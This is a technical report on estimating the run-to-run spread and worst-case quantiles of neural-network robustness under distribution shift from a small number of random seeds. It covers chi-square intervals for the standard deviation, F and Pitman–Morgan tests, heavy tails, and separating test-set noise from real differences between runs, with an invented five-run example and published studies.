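# How many training runs are needed to estimate the spread and the worst cases of robustness

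## Training runs as random draws from a pipeline

Training a neural network involves chance. The software gives the network's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) random starting values, shuffles the training examples, and often switches off random parts of the network during training. Training the same network twice on the same data therefore produces two different models. The two usually score about the same on test data that resembles the training data, but their scores can differ widely on data from elsewhere, such as images from another hospital's scanner. Anyone estimating how robust a training method is must therefore decide how many copies to train.

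In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT 100 times. BERT is a language model that Google researchers had already trained on a large body of text, and fine-tuning continued that training on a narrower task. The task was natural language inference, in which the model decides whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it, or does neither. All 100 runs started from the same BERT and used the same training examples. They differed only in the order of those examples and in the random initial weights of a small classifier on top of BERT. On test sentences from the same source as the training set, the 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%.

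McCoy and colleagues then tested the same models on sentence pairs built to defeat the shortcut of assuming that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". On swaps like this, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%, with a mean of 19%, while guessing would have given 50%. Accuracy varied much less when the trick sentences used the passive voice, with all 100 models scoring between 0% and 4%. Scores on the ordinary test did not distinguish the models that had picked up some grammar from those that had not.

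*Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy, 2026) reports the same kind of variation as in BERT across six fine-tuning runs of a speech-recognition model. The runs' word error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points on held-out recordings like those in the training set, but by up to 8.57 points on Common Voice, a different collection of speech. The run that did best on the held-out recordings did worst on Common Voice.

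The usual explanation is underspecification, which D'Amour describes in *Revisiting Rashomon* (2021) as a situation where many different models fit the task equally well and the training objective doesn't favor any of them, so arbitrary details determine which one results. McCoy and colleagues similarly conjecture, but did not test, that training can end at many equally good solutions and that chance determines which one it reaches.

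### Pipelines, runs and the run distribution

A *pipeline* is the data, architecture, settings, software and everything else that determines how a model is trained, except the random draw. Some papers call it a recipe. A *run* executes the pipeline once with a fresh random seed and produces one model. The *seed* is the number that starts the pseudo-random number generator, so the same seed always produces the same sequence of numbers.

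A *shifted test* uses data from a different distribution than the training data. A run's *shifted score* is its result on such a test, with error rates flipped so that higher is better. The *run distribution* is the probability distribution of the shifted score over all the runs the pipeline could produce. It can never be observed in full, but training and testing a model draws one value from it. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, likewise treat any benchmark result as one realization of a random variable. McCoy and colleagues drew 100 values, enough to see a good deal of the distribution. Samples that large are rare, and most studies of model performance draw between three and ten values, according to Coakley and Gundersen (2026) in *Measuring Deep Learning Performance*. Coakley and Gundersen trained 100 copies in each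 of their 186 experiments.

A pipeline has a separate distribution of run results for each shifted test. The results of the 100 BERT models varied widely on subject-object swaps but very little on passives, so a claim that a pipeline is stable needs to specify the test.

Researchers partly choose what counts as the pipeline and what counts as the random draw. Suppose a team searches for good settings, such as the learning rate, before training its final model. If it searches once and reuses the result for every run, the settings are part of the pipeline. If it searches again for every model, the search procedure is part of the pipeline and the randomness of the search is part of each run. Bouthillier and colleagues found that the search for settings contributed, on average, about as much variance as the random initial weights, so this choice matters in practice. Both choices are legitimate,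 but they define different run distributions, and a report that omits the choice is hard to interpret.

### What a seed changes, and what varies without it

In most training code, the seed sets the initial weights, the order of the examples, how training images are randomly cropped or flipped, and which units dropout randomly switches off at each step to keep the network from relying too heavily on any of them. In some studies it also selects which examples go into the training set. Bouthillier and colleagues compared these sources of variation on five tasks, with 200 seeds for each, and found that resampling the data caused the most variance. The initial weights generally caused less than half as much. A study that keeps its training set fixed therefore leaves out what may be the largest source of variation, which is appropriate only if future runs will use the same training set.

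The remaining sources of randomness all seem to produce about the same amount of variation. In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) trained an image classifier 100 times for each source, such as the initial weights or the data order, varying only that source. The standard deviation of accuracy was between 0.22 and 0.25 percentage points for each source and 0.26 when all of them varied together. They also changed a single weight by the smallest amount a 32-bit number allows and kept everything else identical. After three passes through the data, the altered model's accuracy differed from the original's by 10 points. By the end of training the two accuracies were nearly the same, but over many repetitions this change produced roughly as much variation as any other source. Even a tiny disturbance is therefore enough to produce a different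 model, but these scores are on ordinary test data and don't measure how much the models would differ on a shifted test.

Researchers do not fully agree on when in training this sensitivity matters. *The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025) reports that it occurs in an early "chaotic" phase and fades rapidly. Summers and Dinneen kept training identical for the first 50 of 500 passes and still found nearly the full variation in accuracy. The results may differ because the first group mainly measured how far the networks' weights and internal representations drift apart. This disagreement does not affect how runs are counted.

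Fixing the seed does not remove all the variation either. Graphics processors add long lists of numbers in parallel, in an order that can change from one execution to the next. Computers round at every step, so a different order gives a slightly different sum. In *Randomness in Neural Network Training*, Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained the same image classifier repeatedly with every seed fixed, leaving only this hardware and library noise. Pairs of the resulting models disagreed on 14.68% of test images, compared with 14.89% when the arithmetic was repeatable and the seeds varied. Engineers can force repeatable arithmetic, but this slows training, by around 15% for one widely used library according to Summers and Dinneen, and by up to 746% in the tests by Zhuang and colleagues. Even then, the developers of PyTorch, a common training framework, do not guarantee identical results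 across releases or platforms, or between CPU and GPU (*Reproducibility*, 2026).

A team that fixes the random seed and forces deterministic arithmetic can recreate the same model, which helps with debugging. However many times the team repeats the run, it still has only one draw from the run distribution and learns nothing about the models other seeds would produce.

### Five invented runs and four questions

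The rest of the report works its formulas on one small example. The numbers are invented and come from no experiment. Someone trains a pipeline five times with five fresh seeds and tests each model on the same shifted test. The scores, sorted, are:

**62%, 71%, 74%, 76%, 78%**

The mean is 72.2%. The standard deviation across runs, the typical distance of a run's score from the pipeline's mean, is 6.26 points. By convention, *s* stands for this estimate and σ for the true value, which one could know only by training an unlimited number of models. The range from the lowest score to the highest is 16 points.

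People ask four different questions of a sample like this one.

| Question | What the five runs offer |
|---|---|
| What is the average? | 72.2%, an estimate of the mean over all possible runs |
| How large is the spread? | *s* = 6.26 points; a range of 16 points |
| How bad was the worst run seen? | 62%, a plain fact about these five runs |
| How bad could a future run be? | No single number in the sample answers this |

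Which statistic matters depends on how the results will be used. A researcher who wants to know whether method A tends to beat method B needs the average, with the spread as a guide to how far to trust it. A hospital that will train and deploy one model gets a single draw, so it needs to know how poor that draw could be, which the average does not show. A common mistake is to report the worst run seen as if it were the worst possible. If the lowest score in five runs is 62%, the next run could still score lower, so those runs do not justify a promise of "at least 62%".

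Stating the question about future runs precisely requires the idea of a *quantile*. Suppose we train 1,000 models from the same pipeline and rank them by shifted score. The 5th percentile is the score that 50 of the models fall below, and the 50th percentile, or median, is the score that half of them fall below. A low quantile such as the 5th percentile measures how bad the bad runs are without depending on the single worst model. Because it is a property of the run distribution, five runs can provide only an estimate of it or a bound on it. In the example, the lowest of the five scores is 62%, but five runs are too few to tell whether 2% or 20% of future runs would score lower.

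The other tool is the *confidence interval*, a range of plausible values for an unknown quantity. The "95%" in a 95% interval describes the method that produces it. If many teams each trained five runs from the same pipeline and computed a 95% interval for the pipeline's mean, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true mean. No team can tell whether its own interval is one of those that don't contain the mean.

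For the mean, the textbook interval is

mean ± *t* × *s* / √*n*

where *n* is the number of runs and *t* is a multiplier from Student's t-distribution, which allows for the fact that *s* is itself only an estimate. For five runs and 95% confidence *t* is 2.776. The invented example gives 72.2 ± 2.776 × 6.26 / 2.236, or 72.2 ± 7.8, so the interval runs from about 64.4% to 80.0%. The formula assumes that the run distribution is roughly bell-shaped, and five scores are too few to check that.

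One of the five runs, at 62%, lies outside this interval, which is possible because the interval is for the mean. As *n* grows, the interval shrinks towards a single point, but the spread of individual runs does not shrink. Readers often take "64.4% to 80.0%, with 95% confidence" to mean that 95% of models will score in that band, but that is a claim about quantiles and needs a different calculation.

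### Two assumptions behind every calculation

The calculations in the later sections rest on two assumptions. The first is that the runs are *independent*, meaning that the result of one run carries no information about the random variation in another. Giving each run its own seed normally ensures this. The seeds can be 1 to 5 or five random numbers, as long as nobody chose them after looking at the scores. Selection is the usual way to break the assumption. If a team trains eight models, discards three that look wrong and reports the other five, the discarded runs may well be the ones that matter for a question about bad runs. A team may discard failed runs by a fixed rule, such as "retrain if ordinary test accuracy falls below 80%", but the rule then becomes part of the pipeline and the team has to apply it to future runs as well.

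Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small networks to read handwritten digits and measured the share of test images on which a verification program could prove that no small change to the pixels would alter the answer. That share had a standard deviation of 28.9 points across seeds, against 0.057 points for accuracy. Accuracy varied so little partly because they stopped each run once it reached 99.4%. Le and Cao object to keeping only the most robust network, because this makes the seed one more setting to tune. On a second dataset, of images of the surface of Mars, a network that did well on one half of the test images was only slightly more likely to do well on the other half.

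The other assumption is that the runs come from the same pipeline as the future runs they are supposed to predict. The 100 runs in the BERT experiment are independent draws from the pipeline "fine-tune this particular BERT", so they don't measure how much results vary when a new BERT is trained from scratch before each fine-tuning run. McCoy and colleagues suspected that this larger pipeline might vary even more. To study it, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) trained 25 BERT models from scratch and released them in *The MultiBERTs*.

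Smaller changes to a pipeline can also affect the spread. When Ginjala and colleagues raised the amount of clean training speech from 100 to 460 hours, the standard deviation across seeds grew by a factor of 1.37, although one might expect more data to reduce it. Training for three passes over the data instead of one increased it again, by a factor of 1.2 on their main measure. They conclude that the spread has to be estimated anew for each training regime. A team that measures the spread on a scaled-down version of a pipeline therefore cannot assume that the full version has the same spread.

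The five invented runs are assumed to meet both conditions. They use five fresh seeds, no run was discarded, and every future run comes from the same pipeline and is evaluated on the same shifted test.

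## The standard deviation from a handful of runs

In the five-run example, *s* came to 6.26 points. The calculation takes each score's distance from the mean, squares the distances, adds them, divides by the number of runs minus one and takes the square root:

*s* = √( Σ(*x*ᵢ − *x̄*)² / (*n* − 1) )

Here *x*ᵢ is the score of run *i* and *x̄* is the mean of the *n* scores. The five distances from the mean are −10.2, −1.2, 1.8, 3.8 and 5.8. Their squares add up to 156.8. Dividing by *n* − 1 = 4 gives the variance, *s*² = 39.2, and its square root is the standard deviation, *s* = 6.26.

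The run at 62% accounts for 104 of the 156.8 in summed squared deviations, about two thirds of the total. Without it, the other four runs would have given an *s* of 2.99, about half the value from all five. An *s* estimated from so few runs is weak because a single run can double it.

The divisor is *n* − 1 because the sample mean is calculated from the scores themselves, so they lie closer to it than to the pipeline's true mean. Dividing by *n* would give 5.60 in the example. NumPy's standard deviation function divides by *n* by default, while R's divides by *n* − 1. With 100 runs the choice hardly matters, but with three runs the two results differ by 22%.

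### An interval for σ

The usual interval for σ assumes that the run distribution is normal, that is, bell-shaped. Take each score, subtract the true mean μ and divide by σ. Under the assumption, each result is a draw from the standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If we square *n* such draws and add them up, the total follows a known distribution, the chi-square distribution with *n* degrees of freedom. Nobody knows μ, so we have to use *x̄* in its place, and this costs one degree of freedom. The result is that

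(*n* − 1) *s*² / σ²

follows the chi-square distribution with *n* − 1 degrees of freedom, whatever σ is. Let *a* be the value that this distribution falls below 2.5% of the time, and *b* the value that it exceeds 2.5% of the time. The expression above then lies between *a* and *b* in 95% of samples. Solving for σ gives the interval:

*s* √((*n* − 1)/*b*) ≤ σ ≤ *s* √((*n* − 1)/*a*)

Both limits are multiples of *s*, and the multiples depend only on the number of runs.

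| Runs | Lower limit for σ | Upper limit for σ | Upper limit divided by lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.52 *s* | 6.28 *s* | 12.1 |
| 5 | 0.60 *s* | 2.87 *s* | 4.8 |
| 10 | 0.69 *s* | 1.83 *s* | 2.7 |
| 30 | 0.80 *s* | 1.34 *s* | 1.7 |
| 100 | 0.88 *s* | 1.16 *s* | 1.3 |

Readers can check these multiples with a printed chi-square table. For five runs (four degrees of freedom), GlobalSpec's *Table of Chi-Square Cumulative Distribution* lists *a* = 0.484 and *b* = 11.143, so the multiples are √(4/11.143) = 0.60 and √(4/0.484) = 2.87. For three runs, O'Reilly's *Percentage Points of the Chi-Square Distribution* lists 0.0506 and 7.38. The upper multiple is 6.29 with the rounded 0.0506 and 6.28 with the exact value, −2 ln 0.975 = 0.05064. Printed tables often skip 99 degrees of freedom, but Richland Community College's row for 100 lists 74.222 and 129.561, which also give 0.88 and 1.16.

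In the example, the interval for σ runs from 0.60 × 6.26 to 2.87 × 6.26, or from 3.8 to 18.0 points. The five scores are therefore compatible with a σ of 3.8, where about two thirds of future models will score within 4 points of the pipeline's mean, and with a σ of 18, where about a third will score more than 18 points from it. In the second case, the pipeline is close to useless for anyone who can train only one model. The upper end also fits poorly with the interval's assumption that scores are normally distributed, since a normal distribution with mean 72.2 and standard deviation 18 would put about 6% of runs above 100%.

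The interval extends much further above *s* than below it. Five draws from a wide distribution can land close together by luck, so a small *s* is only weak evidence that σ is small. Five draws from a narrow distribution are much less likely to land far apart, so a large *s* is fairly good evidence that σ isn't tiny. With two runs the limits are 0.45 *s* and 31.9 *s*, so the lower limit is usable but the upper one is too high to be of much use.

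### Bias and precision

Under the normal assumption, *s*² is right on average, but *s* is slightly too low on average because taking the square root shrinks overestimates of the variance more than underestimates. The average of *s* is 0.89σ with three runs, 0.94σ with five and 0.97σ with ten. For the example, dividing 6.26 by 0.94 gives a corrected estimate of 6.66 points. The chi-square interval needs no correction because it uses the exact distribution of *s*².

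A 6% bias is small compared with the scatter. Individual five-run samples give an *s* below σ about 59% of the time, and in one sample out of 40 *s* comes out below 0.35σ. A convenient rule for the scatter is that the relative standard error of *s*, meaning its typical error as a share of σ, is about

1 / √(2(*n* − 1))

If results are roughly normally distributed, the relative standard error of a standard deviation estimated from *n* runs is about 1/√(2(*n* − 1)). That is 35% with five runs and 24% with ten. Reducing it to 10% takes about 51 runs, and 5% takes about 201. Halving the error takes about four times as many runs, as it does for the mean, but the relative error of the standard deviation is usually larger to begin with.

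Teams that train several pipelines can sometimes estimate σ more precisely by pooling the separate estimates, if they are willing to assume that the pipelines share the same σ. *Statistical Techniques* (2019), from the US standards institute NIST, averages the variances, weighted by their degrees of freedom, and takes the square root. Ten pipelines with three runs each have 20 degrees of freedom, the same number as 21 runs of one pipeline, and the interval narrows to between 0.77 and 1.44 times the pooled *s*. Ginjala and colleagues found that the spread of their speech models grew when the amount of training data changed, so the assumption of a shared σ can fail even between two versions of one pipeline.

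### Heavy tails

The chi-square interval depends heavily on the normal assumption, which real robustness scores often violate. *Methods and formulas for 1 Variance*, from the documentation of the statistics package Minitab, says the method is inaccurate for non-normal data "even when the sample size is very large". Large samples make the normal assumption harmless for the interval around a mean, but the error of *s* depends on how often the distribution produces extreme values, and collecting more runs doesn't change how often it does.

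Statisticians measure this tendency with the *excess kurtosis*, written κ. It is the average fourth power of the distance from the mean, divided by σ⁴, minus 3. The subtraction makes κ zero for a normal distribution. Distributions with heavier tails, which produce outliers more often, have positive κ. The variance of *s*² is σ⁴ × (2/(*n* − 1) + κ/*n*) for any distribution with a finite κ, and since a small relative error in *s*² becomes half as large in *s*, the relative standard error of *s* is approximately

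½ √( 2/(*n* − 1) + κ/*n* )

With κ = 0 this reduces to the earlier rule. The value κ = 3 represents a moderately heavy-tailed case. It is the excess kurtosis of the Laplace distribution, whose tails fall off exponentially.

| Runs | Relative error of *s*, κ = 0 | Relative error of *s*, κ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 35% | 52% |
| 10 | 24% | 36% |
| 30 | 13% | 21% |
| 51 | 10% | 16% |
| 100 | 7% | 11% |

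At κ = 3, a team needs about 126 runs to get the 10% precision that 51 runs would give under normality. For large *n*, the true error is √(5/2), or 1.58, times the error the chi-square interval assumes. A nominal 95% interval then contains σ only about 78% of the time, and adding runs does not improve the coverage. This large-*n* approximation is rough at five runs, but it still shows that an interval from 3.8 to 18.0 would be too narrow if the pipeline had heavy tails.

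A team can't look up κ for its own pipeline, and five runs are too few to estimate it reliably. With five scores, the plain sample formula can't give a value above 0.25, however extreme the outlier. In the example it gives −0.5, which suggests lighter tails than normal, while the bias-corrected version that many spreadsheets use gives +1.9 for the same scores. Estimating κ is especially hard when a pipeline occasionally fails badly. If one run in ten collapses to a low score and the rest score nearly alike, κ is about 5, but most five-run samples will contain no collapsed run and show almost no spread. The bootstrap gives an interval for *s* without assuming normality, but it too can only use the runs already made.

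### Why five runs can still reveal a spread

Estimating how much a pipeline's robustness varies takes many runs, but a few can show that it does vary, provided the shifted test set is large enough for its own noise to be small. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained ten copies of a model that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina, changing only the random seed of the fine-tuning stage. They picked two of the ten and compared the models' predicted probabilities with the actual frequency of disease. The two models were nearly identical on the four camera types in the training data but clearly different on a fifth type that neither had seen. Those two runs were enough to refute the idea that the pipeline determines how a model behaves on a new camera.

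Runs also differ a little on ordinary test data, so a team usually wants to know whether they differ *more* on the shifted test. The standard tool is the F test, which divides one sample's variance by the other's. If both samples come from normal distributions with the same σ, this ratio follows the F distribution, whose shape depends on the degrees of freedom of the two samples. With five runs in each sample, and so 4 degrees of freedom each, the ratio of variances exceeds 6.39 only 5% of the time, which corresponds to a ratio of standard deviations above 2.53. A team can therefore reject equal spreads at the 5% level if the shifted *s* is more than about 2.5 times the ordinary *s*. This threshold assumes that the team decided beforehand to look only for a larger spread on the shifted test. If a difference in either direction would have counted as a finding, the threshold is 3.1.

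If the true ratio of the standard deviations equals the five-run threshold of 2.53, the observed ratio will exceed that threshold only half the time. For an 80% chance of detection, the true ratio has to be about 4. With three runs in each sample, the threshold rises to 4.4 and the true ratio needed for an 80% chance rises to 8.7. Small samples can detect large differences in spread but may miss moderate ones, so a non-significant result from five runs is not evidence that the spreads are equal.

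The F test also assumes that the two samples are independent. Ordinary and shifted scores usually aren't, because each model produces one of each, and a model that is good on one test may be good on the other. The Pitman–Morgan test, which E. J. G. Pitman and W. A. Morgan published separately in 1939, handles such pairs. It tests whether the sum and the difference of each run's two scores are correlated across runs. The covariance between the sums and the differences equals the variance of the first score minus the variance of the second, so they are uncorrelated exactly when the two variances are equal. Champely's R function var.test runs this test when the user marks the samples as paired.

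The pairing helps most when the two scores are strongly correlated. If the sample correlation between ordinary and shifted scores is 0.8, five runs reach significance at a ratio of about 2.1 instead of 2.5. If the sample correlation is zero, the Pitman–Morgan test needs a ratio of 3.0, because it uses a degree of freedom to estimate the correlation. Both tests assume normally distributed scores. With heavy tails, the Pitman–Morgan test gives false positives too often, and the problem gets worse with more runs, for the same reason as with the chi-square interval.

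### Fifty image classifiers and thirty larger ones

D'Amour and colleagues measured how large the ratio gets in practice, with enough runs to make the estimates fairly precise. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, changing only the seed. They also fine-tuned BiT, a larger classifier already trained on 300 million images, on ImageNet 30 times. The shifted tests included ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual settings, and ImageNet-C, which applies artificial damage such as pixelation to the ordinary test photographs, here at the highest intensity. The table gives the mean accuracy in per cent, followed in brackets by the standard deviation across runs in percentage points.

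| Test | ResNet-50 (50 runs) | BiT (30 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

For ResNet-50, the standard deviation is about 22 times as large on pixelated images as on ordinary ones (2.4 points against 0.11). With 50 runs, the chi-square interval for the standard deviation on pixelated images is 2.0 to 3.0 points, so the size of the increase is reasonably well known, at least if the scores are roughly normal.

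Five copies would give a poor estimate of the pixelated spread. With a true σ of 2.4 points, 95% of five-run samples would give a pixelated *s* between 0.8 and 4.0 points. But five copies would almost always show that the pixelated spread is larger than the ordinary one. 95% of samples would give an ordinary *s* between 0.04 and 0.18 points, and the bottom of the pixelated range is more than four times the top of that range. The F test would miss a 22-fold difference about one time in 2,000. Smaller differences are harder to detect. D'Amour and colleagues report that the ResNet-50 spread on ObjectNet was only twice the ordinary spread, and five runs would detect a ratio of two about one time in three.

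The type of corruption that produces the most variation also differs between the two classifiers. For ResNet-50 it is pixelation, and for BiT it is contrast, where the spread is more than twice as large as on pixelated images. A team could not have predicted the other spreads from that of one pipeline on one kind of corruption. The 30 BiT models are better described as three pipelines of ten runs each, because each group of ten uses a different way of setting the starting weights of the new final layer. Their standard deviation therefore mixes the variation between seeds with any difference between the three methods.

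D'Amour and colleagues also checked whether the ordinary score predicts the damaged-image score. Across the runs of each classifier the correlations were weak, and every 95% interval contained zero. A team that trains many copies and keeps the one with the best ordinary accuracy would therefore gain little or no robustness to these corruptions. With 50 runs, an observed correlation of zero has a 95% interval of about −0.28 to 0.28. With five runs the interval would be about −0.88 to 0.88, so a handful of runs can show that the damaged-image scores vary but can't show that ordinary scores fail to predict them. On ObjectNet the relationship was somewhat stronger, and for BiT the correlation was 0.47, with an interval that excluded zero.

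### What three seeds allow

Many papers report a standard deviation from three seeds, the least reliable case in the chi-square table. In *Cracks in Embeddings*, Mansur, Yadav and Mishra (2026) tested four models that read chest X-rays. For each model, they kept a large pretrained image encoder fixed and trained a small network on top of it, using clean and deliberately distorted images. They scored the results by AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen image with a disease above a randomly chosen one without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Their main results came from one seed. To check whether the results depended on the seed, they repeated the training with three more and reported the mean and standard deviation of the AUROC, averaged over five kinds of distorted image.

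For the CheXWorld encoder, the three new seeds had a mean of 0.579 and a standard deviation of 0.014. The chi-square limits put σ between 0.007 and 0.088. The upper limit is larger than the 0.079 gap between the mean score and guessing, so the three seeds show that the result varies but put almost no upper limit on how much. Mansur and colleagues do not state whether they divided by *n* or *n* − 1. If they divided by *n*, the standard deviation calculated with *n* − 1 is 0.017 and the interval for σ is 0.009 to 0.108.

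A fourth run, the original one, scored 0.616, which is 2.6 reported standard deviations above the mean of the other three. With *s* estimated from three runs, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 15% of the time, so it is natural to read the original run as one more draw from the same pipeline. Adding it raises *s* by more than half, from 0.014 to 0.022. The lower limit of the interval rises by about 70%, to 0.012, while the upper limit falls by only about 8%, to 0.081.

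Mansur and colleagues conclude that the gains from their training method are not an artefact of one initialisation, but caution that CheXWorld is the most seed-sensitive of the four. The conclusion is well supported for the encoder I-JEPA. Its average score on distorted images was 0.58 without the method. With the method, the three new seeds gave a mean of 0.671 and a standard deviation of 0.006, so the 95% interval for the mean runs from about 0.656 to 0.686. The evidence is weaker for CheXWorld, which scored 0.54 without the method and has an interval for the mean of 0.544 to 0.614 with it. Its gain was about 0.08 with the first seed and half that with the three later ones. The scores without the method also came from a single run each and a smaller set of test images, so their variation is unknown.

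Three seeds can, however, show that two standard deviations differ if the difference is large enough. The other two encoders, X-WIN and RadJEPA, had standard deviations of at most 0.001, and CheXWorld's was at least 14 times as large. With three runs each, a two-sided F test requires a ratio of 6.2 between the standard deviations to detect a difference. Picking the largest and smallest of four standard deviations raises the required ratio to about 12. The observed ratio still exceeds that, though not by much for figures with so few digits. Three seeds can't distinguish the ratio between CheXWorld and I-JEPA, 2.3, from 1. Pooling the four standard deviations to gain degrees of freedom would be a mistake, since the encoders evidently do not share one σ.

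The same arithmetic applies to a larger comparison in *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026), which adapts a model that handles images and text to find objects in unfamiliar kinds of pictures, using only ten labelled images per task. The paper reports every seed's score, although the test images come from the same collections as the training images, so the scores don't measure performance under a shift. It compares soft prompting, which trains a few extra input vectors and leaves the model's weights unchanged, with LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices throughout the network. On a set of thermal-camera images, the three soft-prompting runs scored 16.55, 16.96 and 7.00 out of 100. The first two runs alone give an *s* of 0.29, and adding the third raises it to 5.64.

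In *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It*, the standard deviation of soft prompting averaged 7.9 times that of LoRA across eight datasets. The thermal-camera dataset has a ratio of 36.9, and without it the average is 3.8. Only two of the eight ratios exceed the two-sided threshold of 6.2, and on two datasets LoRA varied more. On one dataset LoRA had only two usable runs, so that ratio is nearly worthless. The other seven datasets, with three runs for both methods, can be combined by summing the logarithms of their variance ratios. If the two methods had equal spread on all seven and the scores were normal, this sum would have mean zero and standard deviation 4.8. The observed sum is 18.2, which is strong evidence that soft prompting usually varies more. The factor by which it varies more is still poorly known for any single dataset.

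## Separating differences between runs from noise in the test

The calculations so far have treated a run's score as an exact measurement of the model. But a test set holds a limited number of examples, and two equally good models can get different numbers of them right by chance. Part of the spread across runs is therefore noise from the test, and this noise grows as the test set shrinks. Shifted test sets are often small because data from an unfamiliar camera or hospital is hard to collect.

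A model's *true accuracy* is the share it would get right of an unlimited supply of examples from the same source as the test set. For a model that always gives the same output for the same input,

variance of scores across runs ≈ variance of true accuracy across runs + test noise

Language models and game-playing agents often choose their outputs partly at random, which adds a third term for the sampling.

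Repeating the test does not reveal the test noise, because a deterministic model gets the same score every time on the same examples. The noise doesn't affect the claim that the fourth model beat the second on these 287 images, but it matters if the claim is that the fourth model is better on images from this camera in general, since a model can score higher on the test without having higher true accuracy.

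### The noise from a fixed test set

Suppose the test set has *M* examples, and let *p*ᵢ be the share of all possible runs that get example *i* right. For a randomly chosen run, the result on example *i* is 1 with probability *p*ᵢ and 0 otherwise, which has variance *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ). If errors are independent, so that an error on one example doesn't make errors on others more likely, these variances add up. The score is the sum of the results divided by *M*, so its variance is the sum divided by *M*²:

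test noise = (1/*M*²) Σ *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)

Examples that every run gets right or every run gets wrong add nothing. The examples that half of the runs get right add the most.

The more familiar binomial formula, *a*(1 − *a*)/*M*, uses only the average accuracy *a*. It would be correct here if every example were equally hard. Otherwise it is too large, because

*a*(1 − *a*) = average of *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ) + variance of *p*ᵢ across examples

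The last term measures how much the examples differ in difficulty. Every run is tested on the same examples, so these differences can't make one run score higher than another. The binomial formula instead estimates how far one model's score on *M* randomly chosen examples is likely to fall from its true accuracy.

Suppose the shifted test in the five-run example has 287 images. Every run gets 167 of them right, every run gets 40 wrong, and half of all runs get each of the other 80 right. The average accuracy is 207/287, or 72.1%, close to the mean of the five scores. The noise variance is 80 × 0.25 / 287² = 0.000243, so the standard deviation is 1.6 points. The binomial formula gives a standard deviation of 2.6 points, and its variance is 2.9 times as large.

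The variance of the five scores was 39.2 squared points, of which test noise accounts for 2.4. The remaining 36.8 correspond to a standard deviation of 6.1 points in true accuracy, so almost all of the spread in the example comes from differences between the runs. With 50 images of the same mixture, the noise would have a standard deviation of 3.7 points, and the scores of five equally good runs would typically span almost 9 points.

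Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, proves that the result of this subtraction, multiplied by *M*/(*M* − 1), is an unbiased estimate of the variance of true accuracy. For 287 images, the factor is 1.003. The proof does not require independent errors. If some runs are better overall, errors on different examples are correlated across runs, and the scores vary more than the formula for independent errors predicts. The estimate measures this excess, which equals the average covariance between the errors on two different test examples. It can be negative when the true variance is near zero.

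Nobody knows the *p*ᵢ exactly, but two runs are enough for a rough estimate of the noise. The probability that exactly one of two runs gets a given example right is 2*p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ), so if *D* is the share of test examples that exactly one of the two gets right, the noise is about *D*/(2*M*). In the example, *D* would be around 40/287, which gives 0.000243 again. With more runs, a team can average *D* over all pairs. Inserting the observed shares from five runs directly into *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ) would underestimate the noise by a fifth on average. Both methods require saving each model's result on each example as well as its total score.

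### Lucky seeds on ordinary test data

Jordan measured the noise on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes with 10,000 test images. He trained the same network 60,000 times, for 64 passes over the data each time, and changed only the seed. Mean accuracy was 94.42%, and the best and worst runs were 1.4 points apart. The standard deviation of the scores was 0.149 points, while independent errors alone would produce 0.145. The excess corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.033 points in true accuracy, so about 95% of the variance was test noise. The binomial formula would have overestimated the variance from test noise by a factor of about 2.5.

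Errors on individual images were also close to independent. One image was classified correctly in 36.2% of runs and another in 60.7%, so if errors were independent, both would be correct in 21.97% of runs. The actual share was 21.83%. Of the roughly 50 million pairs of test images, only five departed from independence by two percentage points or more.

If the differences between runs are mostly noise, a seed that does well on one set of images should do about average on another. Jordan split the test set in half and ranked the runs on one half. The top quarter were only 0.02 points better than average on the other half, and the best run was not above average there. Training many copies and keeping the one that scored best would have gained almost nothing on new images of the same kind.

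This does not hold for every pipeline, even on ordinary data. When Jordan stopped training after four passes, the scores had a standard deviation of 0.56 points. Independent errors alone would give 0.22, and the estimated standard deviation of true accuracy was 0.52. Jordan also fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to decide whether two sentences are paraphrases, using 1,725 test pairs. For the smaller model, the standard deviation was 0.80 points for the scores but only 0.21 for true accuracy. For the larger model, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so lucky seeds did produce better models.

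### Shifted tests

Jordan then trained 1,000 copies of ResNet-18, a smaller version of the ResNet-50 classifier in the previous section, on ImageNet. The estimated standard deviation of true accuracy across these copies was much larger on shifted data than on ordinary data.

| Test set | Kind of images | Standard deviation of true accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Same source as the training data | 0.034 |
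| ImageNet-V2 | A new sample meant to match ImageNet | 0.071 |
| ObjectNet | Familiar objects in unusual settings | 0.179 |
| ImageNet-R | Many sketch-like images | 0.181 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Sketches | 0.257 |

Jordan does not explain the increase under shift. Runs that did well on one shifted set did not generally do better on the others. The strongest correlation was between ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, where scores on one set accounted for 14% of the variance in scores on the other. For every other pair of test sets, the share was below 1%.

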